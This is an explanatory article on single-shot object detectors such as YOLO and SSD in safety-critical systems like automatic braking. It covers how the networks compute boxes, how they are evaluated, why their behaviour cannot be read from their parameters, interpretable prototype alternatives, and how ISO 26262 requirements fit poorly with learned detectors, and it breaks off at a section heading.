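# Deep learning object detectors in safety-critical systems: why YOLO and single-shot detectors are opaque and hard to certify

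## What is a single-shot detector, and what is functional safety?

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians, robots use them to find obstacles, and production lines use them to find faulty parts. Nearly all modern detectors are deep neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called parameters, are learned from example images rather than set by a programmer. A single-shot (or one-stage) detector produces all its boxes in one pass of the image through the network. The best-known family is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which Joseph Redmon and three co-authors introduced in 2015. SSD, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector, followed soon after.

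Functional safety, an older and separate discipline, concerns the part of a system's safety that depends on electrical, electronic and software systems working correctly. It has standards for cars, trains, aircraft and industrial machinery. Both fields matter whenever someone connects a detector to a machine that can hurt people. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source automatic braking system for a car in a driving simulator. SMIRK uses YOLO to search each frame from a forward-facing camera for pedestrians, and applies the brakes when one is in the way.

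### One image through the network

The second version of YOLO, described in *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016), is simple enough to follow by hand. Its input is a colour image of 416 by 416 pixels, or 519,168 numbers.

The first operation is a convolution. A filter, which is a small grid of parameters (3 by 3 is typical), slides across the image. At each position, the program multiplies each parameter by the number underneath it and adds the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. For instance, a filter with negative parameters on the left and positive ones on the right gives high values at vertical edges where dark turns to bright. Each layer has many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting feature maps.

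After a convolution, the network applies a nonlinear activation, a simple function, to each number separately. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), which introduced YOLO, uses an activation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. Without a nonlinear activation, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything more complex.

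Pooling layers shrink the maps by replacing each 2-by-2 block with its largest value, which halves the width and height. Five halvings reduce a 416-by-416 image by a factor of 32, to a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Redmon and Farhadi doubled the number of filters after every pooling step, so the final grid has few cells but many values for each. They chose 416 because it gives an odd number of cells, and so a single central cell, and large objects tend to be in the middle of an image.

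The last layer then predicts five boxes at every cell. Each box has 25 numbers: four for its position and size, one for "objectness" (whether the box contains an object) and 20 for the classes of PASCAL VOC, the benchmark that Redmon and Farhadi used. The layer therefore outputs 5 × 25 = 125 numbers per cell and 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes per image, whether the image shows a crowded crossing or an empty road.

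The program calculates a box's position relative to its cell. It maps the raw output t to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ and adds the cell's column number c, so the box's horizontal centre is at σ(t) + c. For the middle cell (c = 6, counting from 0), a raw output of 0 gives 6.5 cells, or 208 pixels, which is halfway across the image. To get the box's width, the program multiplies the width p of a template, called an anchor box, by exp(s), where s is another raw output. If the template is 64 pixels wide, s = 0 leaves the width at 64 pixels and s = 0.5 increases it to about 106.

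Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a detector's box matches the true one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. The same error in position lowers the IoU more for small objects, a problem that Redmon and colleagues acknowledged in their own detector. A 5-pixel error gives this pedestrian an IoU of 0.78, but gives a pedestrian four times as far away, whose box is only 10 pixels wide, an IoU of 0.33.

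Training sets the parameters without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like. People draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images, the program runs the network on those images, and a formula called the loss turns the differences between the network's output and the human labels into a single number. An optimisation procedure then repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. The original YOLO took about 135 passes through its training images. Redmon and colleagues chose a sum of squared errors because it was easy to optimise, but acknowledged that it did not quite match the accuracy measure they wanted to improve. They also had to adjust it by hand because most cells in most images contain no object, and the training signal from those cells tended to overwhelm the rest. They multiplied errors in box position by 5 and confidence errors for boxes without an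 object by 0.5.

After the last layer, ordinary code multiplies each box's objectness by its class probability and drops every box below a confidence threshold set by a human. For example, an objectness of 0.8 and a "person" probability of 0.9 give a score of 0.72. Because the training target for objectness already includes the IoU, this score combines whether an object is there, whether it is a person and how well the box fits. Benchmarks use extremely low thresholds. *GTR* (2026), which includes timings of several recent YOLO versions, uses 0.001. A car that braked for every box above 0.001 would brake almost constantly, so the designers of a braking system have to choose and justify a much higher threshold.

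Several neighbouring cells usually yield a box for the same pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It takes the highest-scoring box, deletes all boxes of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. The two boxes in the example above have an IoU of 0.6, so NMS deletes the lower-scoring one if the limit is 0.5 but keeps both if it is 0.7, the value in *GTR*. NMS cannot distinguish a duplicate from a second person. If two people walk shoulder to shoulder and their boxes have an IoU of 0.6, NMS with a limit of 0.5 deletes the box of a real pedestrian.

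### Scoring a detector

Evaluators run the detector on images with hand-drawn boxes and count a detection as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box reaches a set level, often 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If the test images contain 100 pedestrians and the detector returns 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, precision is 0.89 and recall is 0.80, with 20 people missed. Lowering the confidence threshold might give 150 boxes, 92 of them correct, which raises recall to 0.92 but reduces precision to 0.61.

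Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one class as the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted over all values of the threshold. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes. On COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes, mAP is usually also averaged over IoU levels from 0.50 to 0.95. The choice of IoU levels greatly affects the score. Redmon and Farhadi reported that YOLOv2 scored 44.0 on COCO at an IoU level of 0.5, but 21.6 when averaged over the levels. By the same averaged measure, it scored 22.4 on medium-sized objects and 5.0 on small ones.

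mAP is a rather poor guide for the braking car. It averages over thresholds, while the car runs at only one, and it weights "person" and "potted plant" equally. When Redmon and Farhadi introduced anchor boxes while developing YOLOv2, mAP slipped from 69.5 to 69.2 but recall rose from 81% to 88%. Someone worried about missed pedestrians would probably have welcomed the change despite the lower mAP, as Redmon and Farhadi did because it left more room to improve. Borg and colleagues list the evaluation of object detection among their main lessons from SMIRK, and found it unintuitive enough that a project team needs internal training in it.

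### SSD, two-stage detectors and the current generation

Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each one. R-CNN, the first of these detectors, used a separate algorithm to generate about 2,000 proposals per image and took more than 40 seconds to process each image. Faster R-CNN used a dedicated neural network to generate proposals. Single-shot detectors skip the proposal stage. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu et al., 2026) describes SSD's contribution as efficient prediction from feature maps at several scales, using "default boxes" that serve the same purpose as YOLO's anchors. The fine maps are used to detect small objects and the coarse maps to detect large ones. YOLO later adopted several scales too. The version analysed in *YOLO* (2022) has three grids, 52, 26 and 13 cells wide, with three anchors per cell, giving 10,647 candidates per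 image.

The purpose of this design was speed. The table gives Redmon and Farhadi's comparison on PASCAL VOC 2007. The last column, calculated from the frame rates, shows how far a car at 50 km/h travels between two processed frames.

| Detector | Type | mAP | Frames per second | Metres between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet) | two-stage | 76.4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| SSD300 | single-shot | 74.3 | 46 | 0.3 |
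| SSD500 | single-shot | 76.8 | 19 | 0.7 |
| YOLO (original) | single-shot | 63.4 | 45 | 0.3 |
| YOLOv2, 416 pixels | single-shot | 76.8 | 67 | 0.2 |

A two-stage design gives engineers one more intermediate result to inspect, the list of proposed regions. But in Faster R-CNN, a trained network produces that list too, so the gain in transparency is small.

Various groups have extended YOLO since Redmon's early versions. The most prominent is Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLO11 and, since January 2026, YOLO26. The larger change in recent versions is that YOLOv10 and YOLO26 can run without a separate NMS step. Both train two sets of output layers side by side. In one, several candidate boxes count as correct for each object, which gives a rich training signal. In the other, only one box per object counts as correct, so the network learns to give duplicates low scores. Accuracy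 is slightly lower without NMS. Ultralytics reports 40.9 to 57.5 mAP on COCO for the YOLO26 models with it and 40.1 to 56.9 without. Removing NMS also has a drawback for safety reviewers, because trained parameters replace a few lines of code that anyone can read.

YOLO27 would go further. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2026), a survey dated 17 September, describes a family whose design depends on model size. The two compact models remain convolutional and can run with or without NMS. The medium and large models run without NMS. They use a transformer decoder, which starts from a fixed set of learned "queries" and refines them into final boxes by weighing each against features from the whole image. These models still count as single-shot because no separate stage proposes regions. The survey gives 42.3 to 60.4 mAP on COCO and rightly treats the figures as preliminary, since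 in November 2026 Ultralytics still listed YOLO27 as "coming soon", with no weights to download and no launch date. YOLO26 was therefore the newest Ultralytics YOLO available for use in products. In December the company launched a different kind of detector, Ultralytics VLM, which finds objects from a plain-language description. Its main use is labelling images for customers to train a YOLO model on.

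### The vocabulary of functional safety

Safety engineers begin with hazards, the states of a system that could lead to harm. The braking car has at least two. It may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or brake hard for nothing with a lorry close behind. The first corresponds to a missed detection and the second to a false one, so moving the confidence threshold trades one hazard against the other. Developers face the same trade-off earlier, when they choose which of several trained models to keep. Borg and colleagues found that their formula for ranking candidate models involved essential trade-offs of this sort, and that the whole team had to agree on the formula.

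Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could still control it. Together, these ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. IEC 61508, the general standard behind many industrial ones, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. For software, the level determines how rigorous development and testing must be, but it does not set a permitted error rate. This is awkward for object detectors, which are expected to make some errors.

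Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards, first for the system and then for its parts. Suppose the car drives at 50 km/h, brakes at 8 m/s² and needs half a second to decide and build up brake pressure. It covers about 7 metres in that half second and another 12 while braking, so the detector must have found the pedestrian by the time 19 metres remain. At 30 frames per second, the car travels just under half a metre per frame, so ten misses in a row delay detection by 4.6 metres. A sensible requirement for the detector therefore specifies distances and runs of consecutive frames, neither of which can be determined from an mAP score.

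Verification checks, by review, analysis and test, that the finished product meets its specification. Validation checks whether the specification itself was right for the real world. In an independent assessment, someone with no stake in the project's schedule examines the work. All of this work contributes to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work, including roads, speeds, light and weather.

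ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera, a corrupted memory cell or a programming error. A detector with none of these faults can still miss a pedestrian at dusk. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, and a second standard, ISO 21448 on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers it. Borg and colleagues point out that a system that satisfies ISO 26262 can still be hazardous because its perception is inadequate.

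### Who certifies what

Assessors normally judge a detector as part of a system, because the harm from a detection error depends on how the output is used. Missing a person is a nuisance in a photo album but could cause a death if the detector is in a car. A certificate for YOLO alone would therefore mean little. Responsibility is divided along the supply chain. The supplier of the camera unit argues that its detector meets the requirements it was given, and the car maker argues that the camera, software and brakes together keep the hazards under control. An independent assessor, in a separate department or at an outside firm, examines these arguments. Public authorities regulate the vehicle as a whole. In Europe, an approval authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its cars meet the federal standards, and the regulator can investigate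 afterwards. Aviation authorities also certify aircraft and equipment, and examine the software as part of that process.

The safety case for SMIRK has the same structure. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing the safety of machine-learning components. It starts with the safety requirements of the whole system and derives requirements for the learned component from them. It then covers the model's data, training and verification, and ends with integration tests of the model in the system within the ODD. The argument for the detector is valid only for that system and ODD. If the car maker later moves the camera from the windscreen to the bumper, somebody has to make the case for the detector again, even if the detector itself hasn't changed.

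## Why can nobody read a detector's behaviour from its parameters?

Jocher and colleagues publish the code and trained parameters of the YOLO26 detector under an open-source licence, and Ultralytics' *YOLO26 Training Recipe* explains how to print its more than 100 training settings from the model files. An assessor can feed in any image and inspect every intermediate number. But to find out whether the detector will detect a pedestrian in a grey coat at dusk, the assessor still has to run it on pictures of such pedestrians. People call a system like this a black box, a phrase that covers three separate problems.

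### Secret, too complicated, or without a specification

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distinguishes models that are secret because their owners treat them as property from models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend. Her example of a secret model is COMPAS, a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The company behind it does not reveal the formula, but Rudin infers from the documentation that people could understand it if they saw it. YOLO26 is publicly available but too complicated for anyone to follow.

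The third problem, which is independent of the other two, is the lack of a specification to compare the behaviour with. A program that sorts numbers can be specified in one sentence: the output contains the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. Engineers could check even an unreadable neural network against that sentence, one output at a time. The task "put a box around every person" has no such specification, because nobody has defined "person" in terms of pixels. Developers have labelled images instead, which don't determine what the detector should do with every other image. They can specify parts of the behaviour. For example, a few lines of code can check that no two "person" boxes have an IoU above 0.5, including in the version of YOLO26 that runs without NMS. No such code can check that each box contains a person, because that would require a perfect detector.

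Open-source YOLO is still hard to understand because it is complex and lacks a specification, and publishing more files would help with neither problem. If a supplier also keeps a detector's parameters secret, that adds a third problem.

### Counting the parameters

A convolutional layer that turns 256 feature maps into 512 with 3 × 3 filters has 1,179,648 weights. Each of its 512 filters covers a 3 × 3 window on all 256 incoming maps at once, so it has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights. Each filter also has a bias, a constant that the program adds to the filter's weighted sum, which adds 512 parameters. Layers of this shape are common in detectors that, like YOLOv2, double the number of filters after a pooling step.

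The program applies each of these weights at every position as the filters slide across the maps. On a grid of 26 by 26 cells, that means 676 positions and about 797 million multiplications for this one layer. An engineer who adjusted a weight by hand to improve detection at the left kerb would therefore also change the response everywhere else, in every image.

The YOLO26 model page gives the parameter counts for five model sizes. The last column of the table is calculated from these counts and shows how long a person would need to read every parameter at one per second without a break.

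| Model | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | mAP on COCO | Days to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26n | 2.4 | 5.5 | 40.9 | 28 |
| YOLO26s | 9.5 | 20.9 | 48.6 | 110 |
| YOLO26m | 20.4 | 68.4 | 53.1 | 236 |
| YOLO26l | 24.8 | 86.8 | 55.0 | 287 |
| YOLO26x | 55.7 | 194.4 | 57.5 | 645 |

These totals are for the slimmed-down network that runs in a product. The files developers download can be larger because they also contain the second set of output layers from training. The older SSD300 and YOLOv3 have tens of millions of parameters each. None of these networks is large by current standards. At four bytes per parameter, YOLO26n takes up less than 10 megabytes.

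### What happens when layers are stacked

One layer on its own is fairly easy to understand. The trouble starts when its output becomes the input of another nonlinear layer, which a network with a single input number can show. It uses the activation ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For x between 0 and 1, let

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

Up to x = 0.5, the second term is 0, so T(x) = 2x. Above 0.5, T(x) = 2x − 4(x − 0.5) = 2 − 2x. The graph has two linear pieces, rising from 0 to 1 and then falling back to 0, like a tent. Computing T takes two units, one for each ReLU.

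Applying T to its own output gives a graph with four straight pieces. As x goes from 0 to 0.5, T(x) passes through every value from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from 0.5 to 1, T(x) passes through the same values in reverse, so T(T(x)) traces a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, because every rising or falling piece becomes a full tent. With n applications, 2n units produce 2ⁿ pieces, so ten applications produce 1,024 pieces from 20 units. A network with a single layer of ReLU units would need at least 1,023 of them to produce the same graph, because each unit adds at most one bend.

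The output is extremely sensitive to x, because each piece has a slope of 1,024 or −1,024. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/1,024. The output is just as sensitive to the parameters. At x = 0.25, the first tent gives 0.5, the second gives 1, and the remaining eight all give 0. Changing the first tent's factor from 2 to 1.9 makes the ten values 0.475, 0.95, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. The final output is then 0.8 instead of 0, which nobody would guess from the altered factor.

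Anyone who knows that this network computes a repeated tent can work out its value at any point, and that rule is much shorter than a list of 1,024 pieces. The example therefore does not prove that deep networks are incomprehensible. It is also an extreme case, and a trained network may have far fewer bends than its size allows. But a person designed the tent network and can explain its rule, whereas training a detector produces parameters without such a rule, and nobody has yet extracted one that accounts for a whole detector.

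Nobody could read the detector's behaviour from a list of its linear pieces either. The activation function in the original YOLO also has two slopes, so networks that use it consist of linear pieces too, up to the simple functions that turn the last outputs into boxes and scores. Which piece applies to an image depends on which slope applies at each unit. A layer with 512 feature maps of 26 by 26 has 346,112 units, so there are 2 to the power of 346,112 possible combinations of slopes, a number with more than 100,000 digits. Most of these combinations probably never occur, but the ones that do are still far too many to list. Each entry would also be a formula with 519,168 coefficients, one for every number in the input image. A program can calculate the formula that applies to a given image, and some methods for explaining detections start from it, but it holds only for that image and others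 very close to it.

Some later YOLO versions have no linear pieces to list, because their activation functions are smooth curves. Sapkota and Karkee list Mish as an activation for YOLOv4 and SiLU for YOLOv5. SiLU multiplies each number by its own logistic value, x·σ(x).

### Why single weights mean so little

Reading a network unit by unit is more promising, but it fails when the network represents a feature by a combination of units. If one unit responded to wheels and another to faces, a reader could follow the weights from those units to the final score. Reading single units can work in the first layer, where some filters plainly respond to vertical edges.

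Suppose an image patch has two features of strengths a and b, and that one unit has the value a + b and its neighbour a − b. If a filter in the next layer gives both units a weight of 0.5, its sum is a. If it gives them weights of 0.5 and −0.5, its sum is b. The first unit's weight is 0.5 in both cases, so it does not reveal which feature the filter picks out. For the layer with 256 incoming maps, a reader would have to consider all 2,304 weights of a filter together and know what each incoming map represents, which depends in the same way on the layer before. Training does nothing to prevent such mixtures, because the loss depends only on the network's output. If the boxes are the same, the loss is the same whether each unit represents one feature or a mixture.

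A network can also represent more features than it has units. Two units can represent three features if the first feature sets them to (1, 0), the second to (−0.5, 0.87) and the third to (−0.5, −0.87). To test for the first feature, the next layer multiplies the two values by 1 and 0 and adds the results. The sum is 1 if the first feature is present and −0.5 if either of the others is, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. Tests for the other two features work the same way, using their own pairs as weights. The scheme is reliable as long as only one of the three features is present at a time, which is a reasonable assumption for images because most features are absent from most places. But someone who sees −0.5 in the first unit cannot tell whether it comes from the second feature or the third.

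Engineers can try to train a network so that its internal numbers have separate meanings. Romeo Valentin's master's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2022), applies this idea to a network that uses images from an aircraft's camera to estimate how far the aircraft is to one side on a runway and how far it has turned. Valentin proposes a test that tries to predict each quantity from the network's internal numbers, and passes the network only if a single internal number has predictive power for each. An engineer could then check that the number for sideways position changes correctly as the aircraft moves across the runway. The approach needs a short list of quantities that describe the task, and Valentin deliberately restricts the problem so that such a list exists. No comparable list is available for pedestrians, who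 vary in posture, clothing, size and lighting, and may be half hidden behind a parked van.

### Is the number of parameters to blame?

Valentin's analysis suggests that the number of parameters only partly explains why nobody can read a detector's behaviour from them. He says the huge number of intermediate values, often millions, makes it infeasible to go through all inputs or all paths through the computation. He treats the values' lack of symbolic meaning as a separate obstacle. None of them stands for something an engineer could name, such as a distance or an angle, which makes it hard or impossible to check whether a network has captured a known mechanism. A smaller network does not necessarily have more values that an engineer could name.

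Airliners fly with certified software that runs to millions of lines, more than any one reviewer could keep in mind. Reviewers cope by dividing it up. A function that calculates stopping distance has named inputs, its own requirement and its own tests, so someone can review it without reading the rest. A layer in the middle of YOLO26 has no requirement of its own, so dividing the network into parts doesn't make it any easier to read.

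Small networks are not reliably readable either. YOLO26n has about one twenty-third of the parameters of YOLO26x, so reading them would take four weeks instead of 21 months, but the reader would still not know how the network detects pedestrians. The ten-tent network has only 60 parameters (an input weight, a bias and an output weight for each of its 20 units), and even these would be hard to understand as a bare list. A reader could work out what that network does by plotting its function, because it has one input, but nobody can plot a function of 519,168 inputs. The number of inputs may therefore matter as much as the number of parameters, and removing parameters does not reduce it.

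A recent change to YOLO shows that a smaller network can give a reviewer less information. YOLO11, the predecessor of YOLO26, typically predicts 16 numbers for each side of a box, which form a probability distribution over possible positions. Jocher and colleagues report that removing the module responsible reduces the smallest YOLO11 model from 2.6 to 2.3 million parameters and its computation by 20%. YOLO26 omits the module and predicts one number per side, which also makes the network easier to run on different chips. However, reviewers lose the hint that the spread of the distribution gave about how uncertain the position was.

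Pruning goes further by deleting the weights that contribute least, after which engineers usually train the remaining ones a little more. Deleting 90% of YOLO26x would leave 5.6 million parameters, over twice as many as in YOLO26n. Even if engineers could prune a detector to 1,000 parameters without losing accuracy, they would still have no specification of what it should do in images outside the labelled collection. A detector written entirely by hand would also lack that specification, because the problem comes from the task.

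Detectors become much harder to verify with formal proof tools as their number of units grows. This is a good reason to prefer small detectors, though their behaviour can't be read from their parameters either.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin thinks it is a mistake to keep a black box and add a second model to explain it, which is the usual response to complexity. She argues that an explanation that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, while one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users cannot tell which explanations to trust. For high-stakes decisions, she wants models simple or constrained enough that people can follow the actual computation.

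Rudin rejects the standard objection that interpretable models are generally less accurate. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful data. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and number of previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could then correct.

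Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models. For a finite dataset, many different models often have nearly the same accuracy. Rudin calls these the Rashomon set, and argues that a large and varied set probably includes at least one model that people can understand. Detectors seem to have a large set of this kind. For example, SSD500 and YOLOv2 tied on mAP in Redmon and Farhadi's comparison despite their different designs. But Rudin makes clear that her argument is only about probability, and the known detectors near the top of the benchmarks are all deep networks. Her evidence from tables doesn't carry over easily to images, because "age" and "previous offences" already mean something before any learning takes place. A formula that adds up three pixel values is short but useless for finding people, and Rudin accepts that keeping a model short makes no sense when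 the inputs are pixels.

For images, Rudin therefore suggests a different kind of interpretability, based on how experts explain what they see. A birdwatcher might point to a bird's head and throat and say that they look like those of a clay-colored sparrow. A prototype network works in a similar way. During training, it selects parts of training images as prototypes for each class. For a new image, it measures how closely parts of the image resemble the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each class. Because the network computes the score from these similarities, no second model is needed to explain it. According to Rudin, these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones her colleagues had derived them from.

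That was for classifying whole images. Detection is harder, since the network must also locate an unknown number of objects, but researchers have begun to transfer the idea. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review, describes a combination of Faster R-CNN with a prototype network that reportedly maintains the accuracy of the original. More relevant to YOLO is the work of Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, who put one prototype per class into a single-shot detector, at each of several scales, along with one for the background. They compared it with YOLOv8:

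| Test images | Measure | YOLOv8 | PIEDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | mAP over several IoU levels | 44.4 | 47.5 |
| ExDark (low light) | mAP at IoU 0.5 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| RTTS (real haze) | mAP at IoU 0.5 | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| VOC2012-FOG (artificial haze) | mAP at IoU 0.5 | 58.9 | 63.7 |

PIEDet was also slightly smaller, with 10.8 million parameters to 11.2 million, and slightly faster. This is the best evidence so far for Rudin's claim that a detector can be interpretable without losing accuracy. However, Xiang and colleagues did not test it on COCO, and they used a single random seed, so we don't know how much the scores vary between training runs.

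The more serious doubt is how much of PIEDet people can interpret. At each cell, the program multiplies a list of features by the numbers in the "person" prototype, adds the products and a bias, and applies the logistic function. An ordinary YOLO computes its class score in almost the same way, with a learned list of weights in place of the prototype. PIEDet mainly adds terms to the loss that keep the prototypes of different classes distinct and push high scores towards the inside of labelled boxes. Rudin's bird networks can display the training image behind each prototype, but a PIEDet prototype is just a list of numbers, so a reader learns where the "person" prototype matched but not what it depicts. The map covers a whole class, so two pedestrians share one. The layers that produce the features and those that position the boxes are as opaque as before.

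Opaque features are a problem for prototype networks generally. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed that such a network could still classify bird species with 85% accuracy when its prototypes came from pictures of cars. Image parts that the network represents as similar can look different to a person, so a pair that does look alike may give false reassurance.

In other recent work on image classification, interpretable and ordinary networks perform more similarly. *Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography* (2026) compares an ordinary network with a prototype version for finding flaws in ceramic composites for aircraft. The two are nearly equal on overall measures, but the prototype version has better precision and lower recall. The paper calls the loss an "interpretability tax". The loss is small, but lower recall means more missed flaws,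 which are more dangerous here than false alarms, as missed pedestrians are for a braking car. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes building truly interpretable models that are as accurate as black boxes as an unresolved challenge. The claim that no interpretable model can match a detector on raw images is therefore too strong if a readable final step is enough, but it still appears correct if people must be able to follow the computation from the pixels to the box.

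Partial interpretability can still be useful. Rudin cites a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment and nothing about the patient's lungs. A detector that scored "person" highly wherever it found a zebra crossing would have a similar flaw, and a map of prototype matches might expose it before the car reached the road. Rudin also proposes that organizations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A supplier of pedestrian detectors would then have to train something like PIEDet on the same images and publish both recall figures.

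## Which demands of the established safety standards does a detector fail to meet?

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software development for cars and follows the "V model". On the way down the V, engineers write safety requirements for the software, divide it into units, and design and code each unit. On the way up, they test the units, put them together and test the whole. They check the result of each step against the previous one, so an assessor can trace a line of code back to the hazard it guards against. Part 6 lists methods for each step and grades them for each ASIL as recommended, highly recommended or neither.

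ISO developed the standard for cars with human drivers and for functions such as airbags, stability control and emergency brake assist, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). For comparison with a detector, a simple function of this kind could take the car's speed v in metres per second and the distance d in metres to an obstacle, measured by radar. With the delay and braking strength assumed earlier, it should brake if d is less than 0.5v + v²/16, which gives the same 19 metres at 50 km/h.

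Part 6's safety methods don't apply to some detectors because they are not assigned an ASIL. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If its perception software misjudges the road, the feature may switch on where the driver still needs to steer. They judged that severe injuries were possible but assigned no ASIL because the driver remains responsible. The same reasoning could leave a missed pedestrian without an ASIL in a car with an attentive driver, while some kinds of unintended braking get ASIL C. Abbaspour and colleagues still want developers to analyse components without an ASIL under ISO 21448. For detectors that do have an ASIL, the difficulties start with their requirements.

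### Requirements: what is a pedestrian?

Part 6 requires each unit's specification to be detailed enough to implement. For the braking function, the formula is the specification. An engineer can trace it to one line of code and to tests on either side of the threshold, such as 18.9 and 19.1 metres at 50 km/h.

The detector's top-level requirement, to find every pedestrian within 19 metres, is easy to write. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) accept in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that engineers can trace such a requirement to a hazard. Refining it further is difficult because nobody can specify which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

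Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try two partial definitions of a pedestrian. Under the first, anything standing with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is a pedestrian, which leaves out a person in a wheelchair and anyone whose head is behind another object. Under the second, a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, which rules out some objects but cannot establish that any object is a pedestrian. The first definition also has what they call a grounding problem. Like "pedestrian", "leg" and "torso" have no definition in pixels, so a program that checked the definition would need a leg detector, which would lack a specification for the same reason.

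Another kind of partial specification describes how the output should respond when the input changes. Let F be the detector, g a function that shifts an image sideways and g′ one that shifts boxes by the same distance. Then F(g(I)) should equal g′(F(I)) for every image I, apart from objects that leave the frame. Testing this doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. Convolutional networks nearly satisfy the rule by design, but YOLOv2 reduces the image to a grid of cells that are each 32 pixels wide, so only shifts by whole cells can satisfy it exactly, and edge effects disturb even those. Salay and Czarnecki suggest similar rules for snow, light and season, which should not change the boxes. The snow rule also needs a limit on how heavy the snow can be before missing a pedestrian is excusable.

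Developers cover everything else with examples. Salay and Czarnecki propose writing requirements for the dataset, with more images of riskier situations. An assessor could then trace a requirement about pedestrians at dusk to, say, 3,000 labelled images of them, but not to particular parameters, because training adjusts the parameters in response to all the images together. Salay and Czarnecki add that training cannot count as verification, since it only fits the model to its examples.

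Changes are harder to control for the same reason. If the developers add 500 images of wheelchair users and retrain, almost any parameter may change, and the detector may get worse at finding cyclists. By contrast, correcting the braking formula changes one line, which reviewers can examine. Salay and colleagues point out that retraining can produce a different network even from the same images, which makes it hard to reuse earlier safety assessments.

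Salay and Czarnecki would therefore allow machine learning only where developers cannot specify the task completely. They think engineers could specify and program "detect obstacles within 10 metres" using radar or laser sensors, and a car that only has to avoid collisions may need nothing more. The rule is sensible, but the boundary is less sharp than they suggest, because a programmer would still have to decide whether a drifting plastic bag counts as an obstacle.

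### Architecture, unit design and review

Part 6 calls for an architecture of small units, each with one clear purpose. The braking software divides into units that read the speed, read the distance and make the comparison. A detector divides into image preparation, the network and NMS, but the network remains a single unit with millions of parameters. Salay and colleagues recommend using machine learning only for individual units within a programmed architecture. They advise against "end-to-end" networks that steer directly from sensor data, because these have no stable units. A YOLO detector that passes its boxes to ordinary braking code follows that recommendation.

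Part 6 lists ten principles for unit design, including a single entry and exit point for each function, limited use of pointers and no recursion. A careful programmer could follow them when writing the code that runs a YOLO network. But the same code would run a useless detector equally well, because only the parameters would differ. The principles have no meaning for parameters. For example, one principle forbids using a variable name twice, which cannot apply to weights because they do not have names.

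Reviewers then verify the unit by walking through it, inspecting it and analysing it with tools. In the braking function, a reviewer might notice that the speed arrives in km/h although the formula expects metres per second. With this error, a car travelling at 50 km/h would brake for obstacles 181 metres away instead of 19. Nobody could spot a comparable mistake by reading a detector's filters. Salay and Czarnecki observe that people could review a readable pedestrian classifier even without a specification, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like. Neural networks are too opaque for such a review, which could have partly made up for the missing specification.

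### Unit testing and integration

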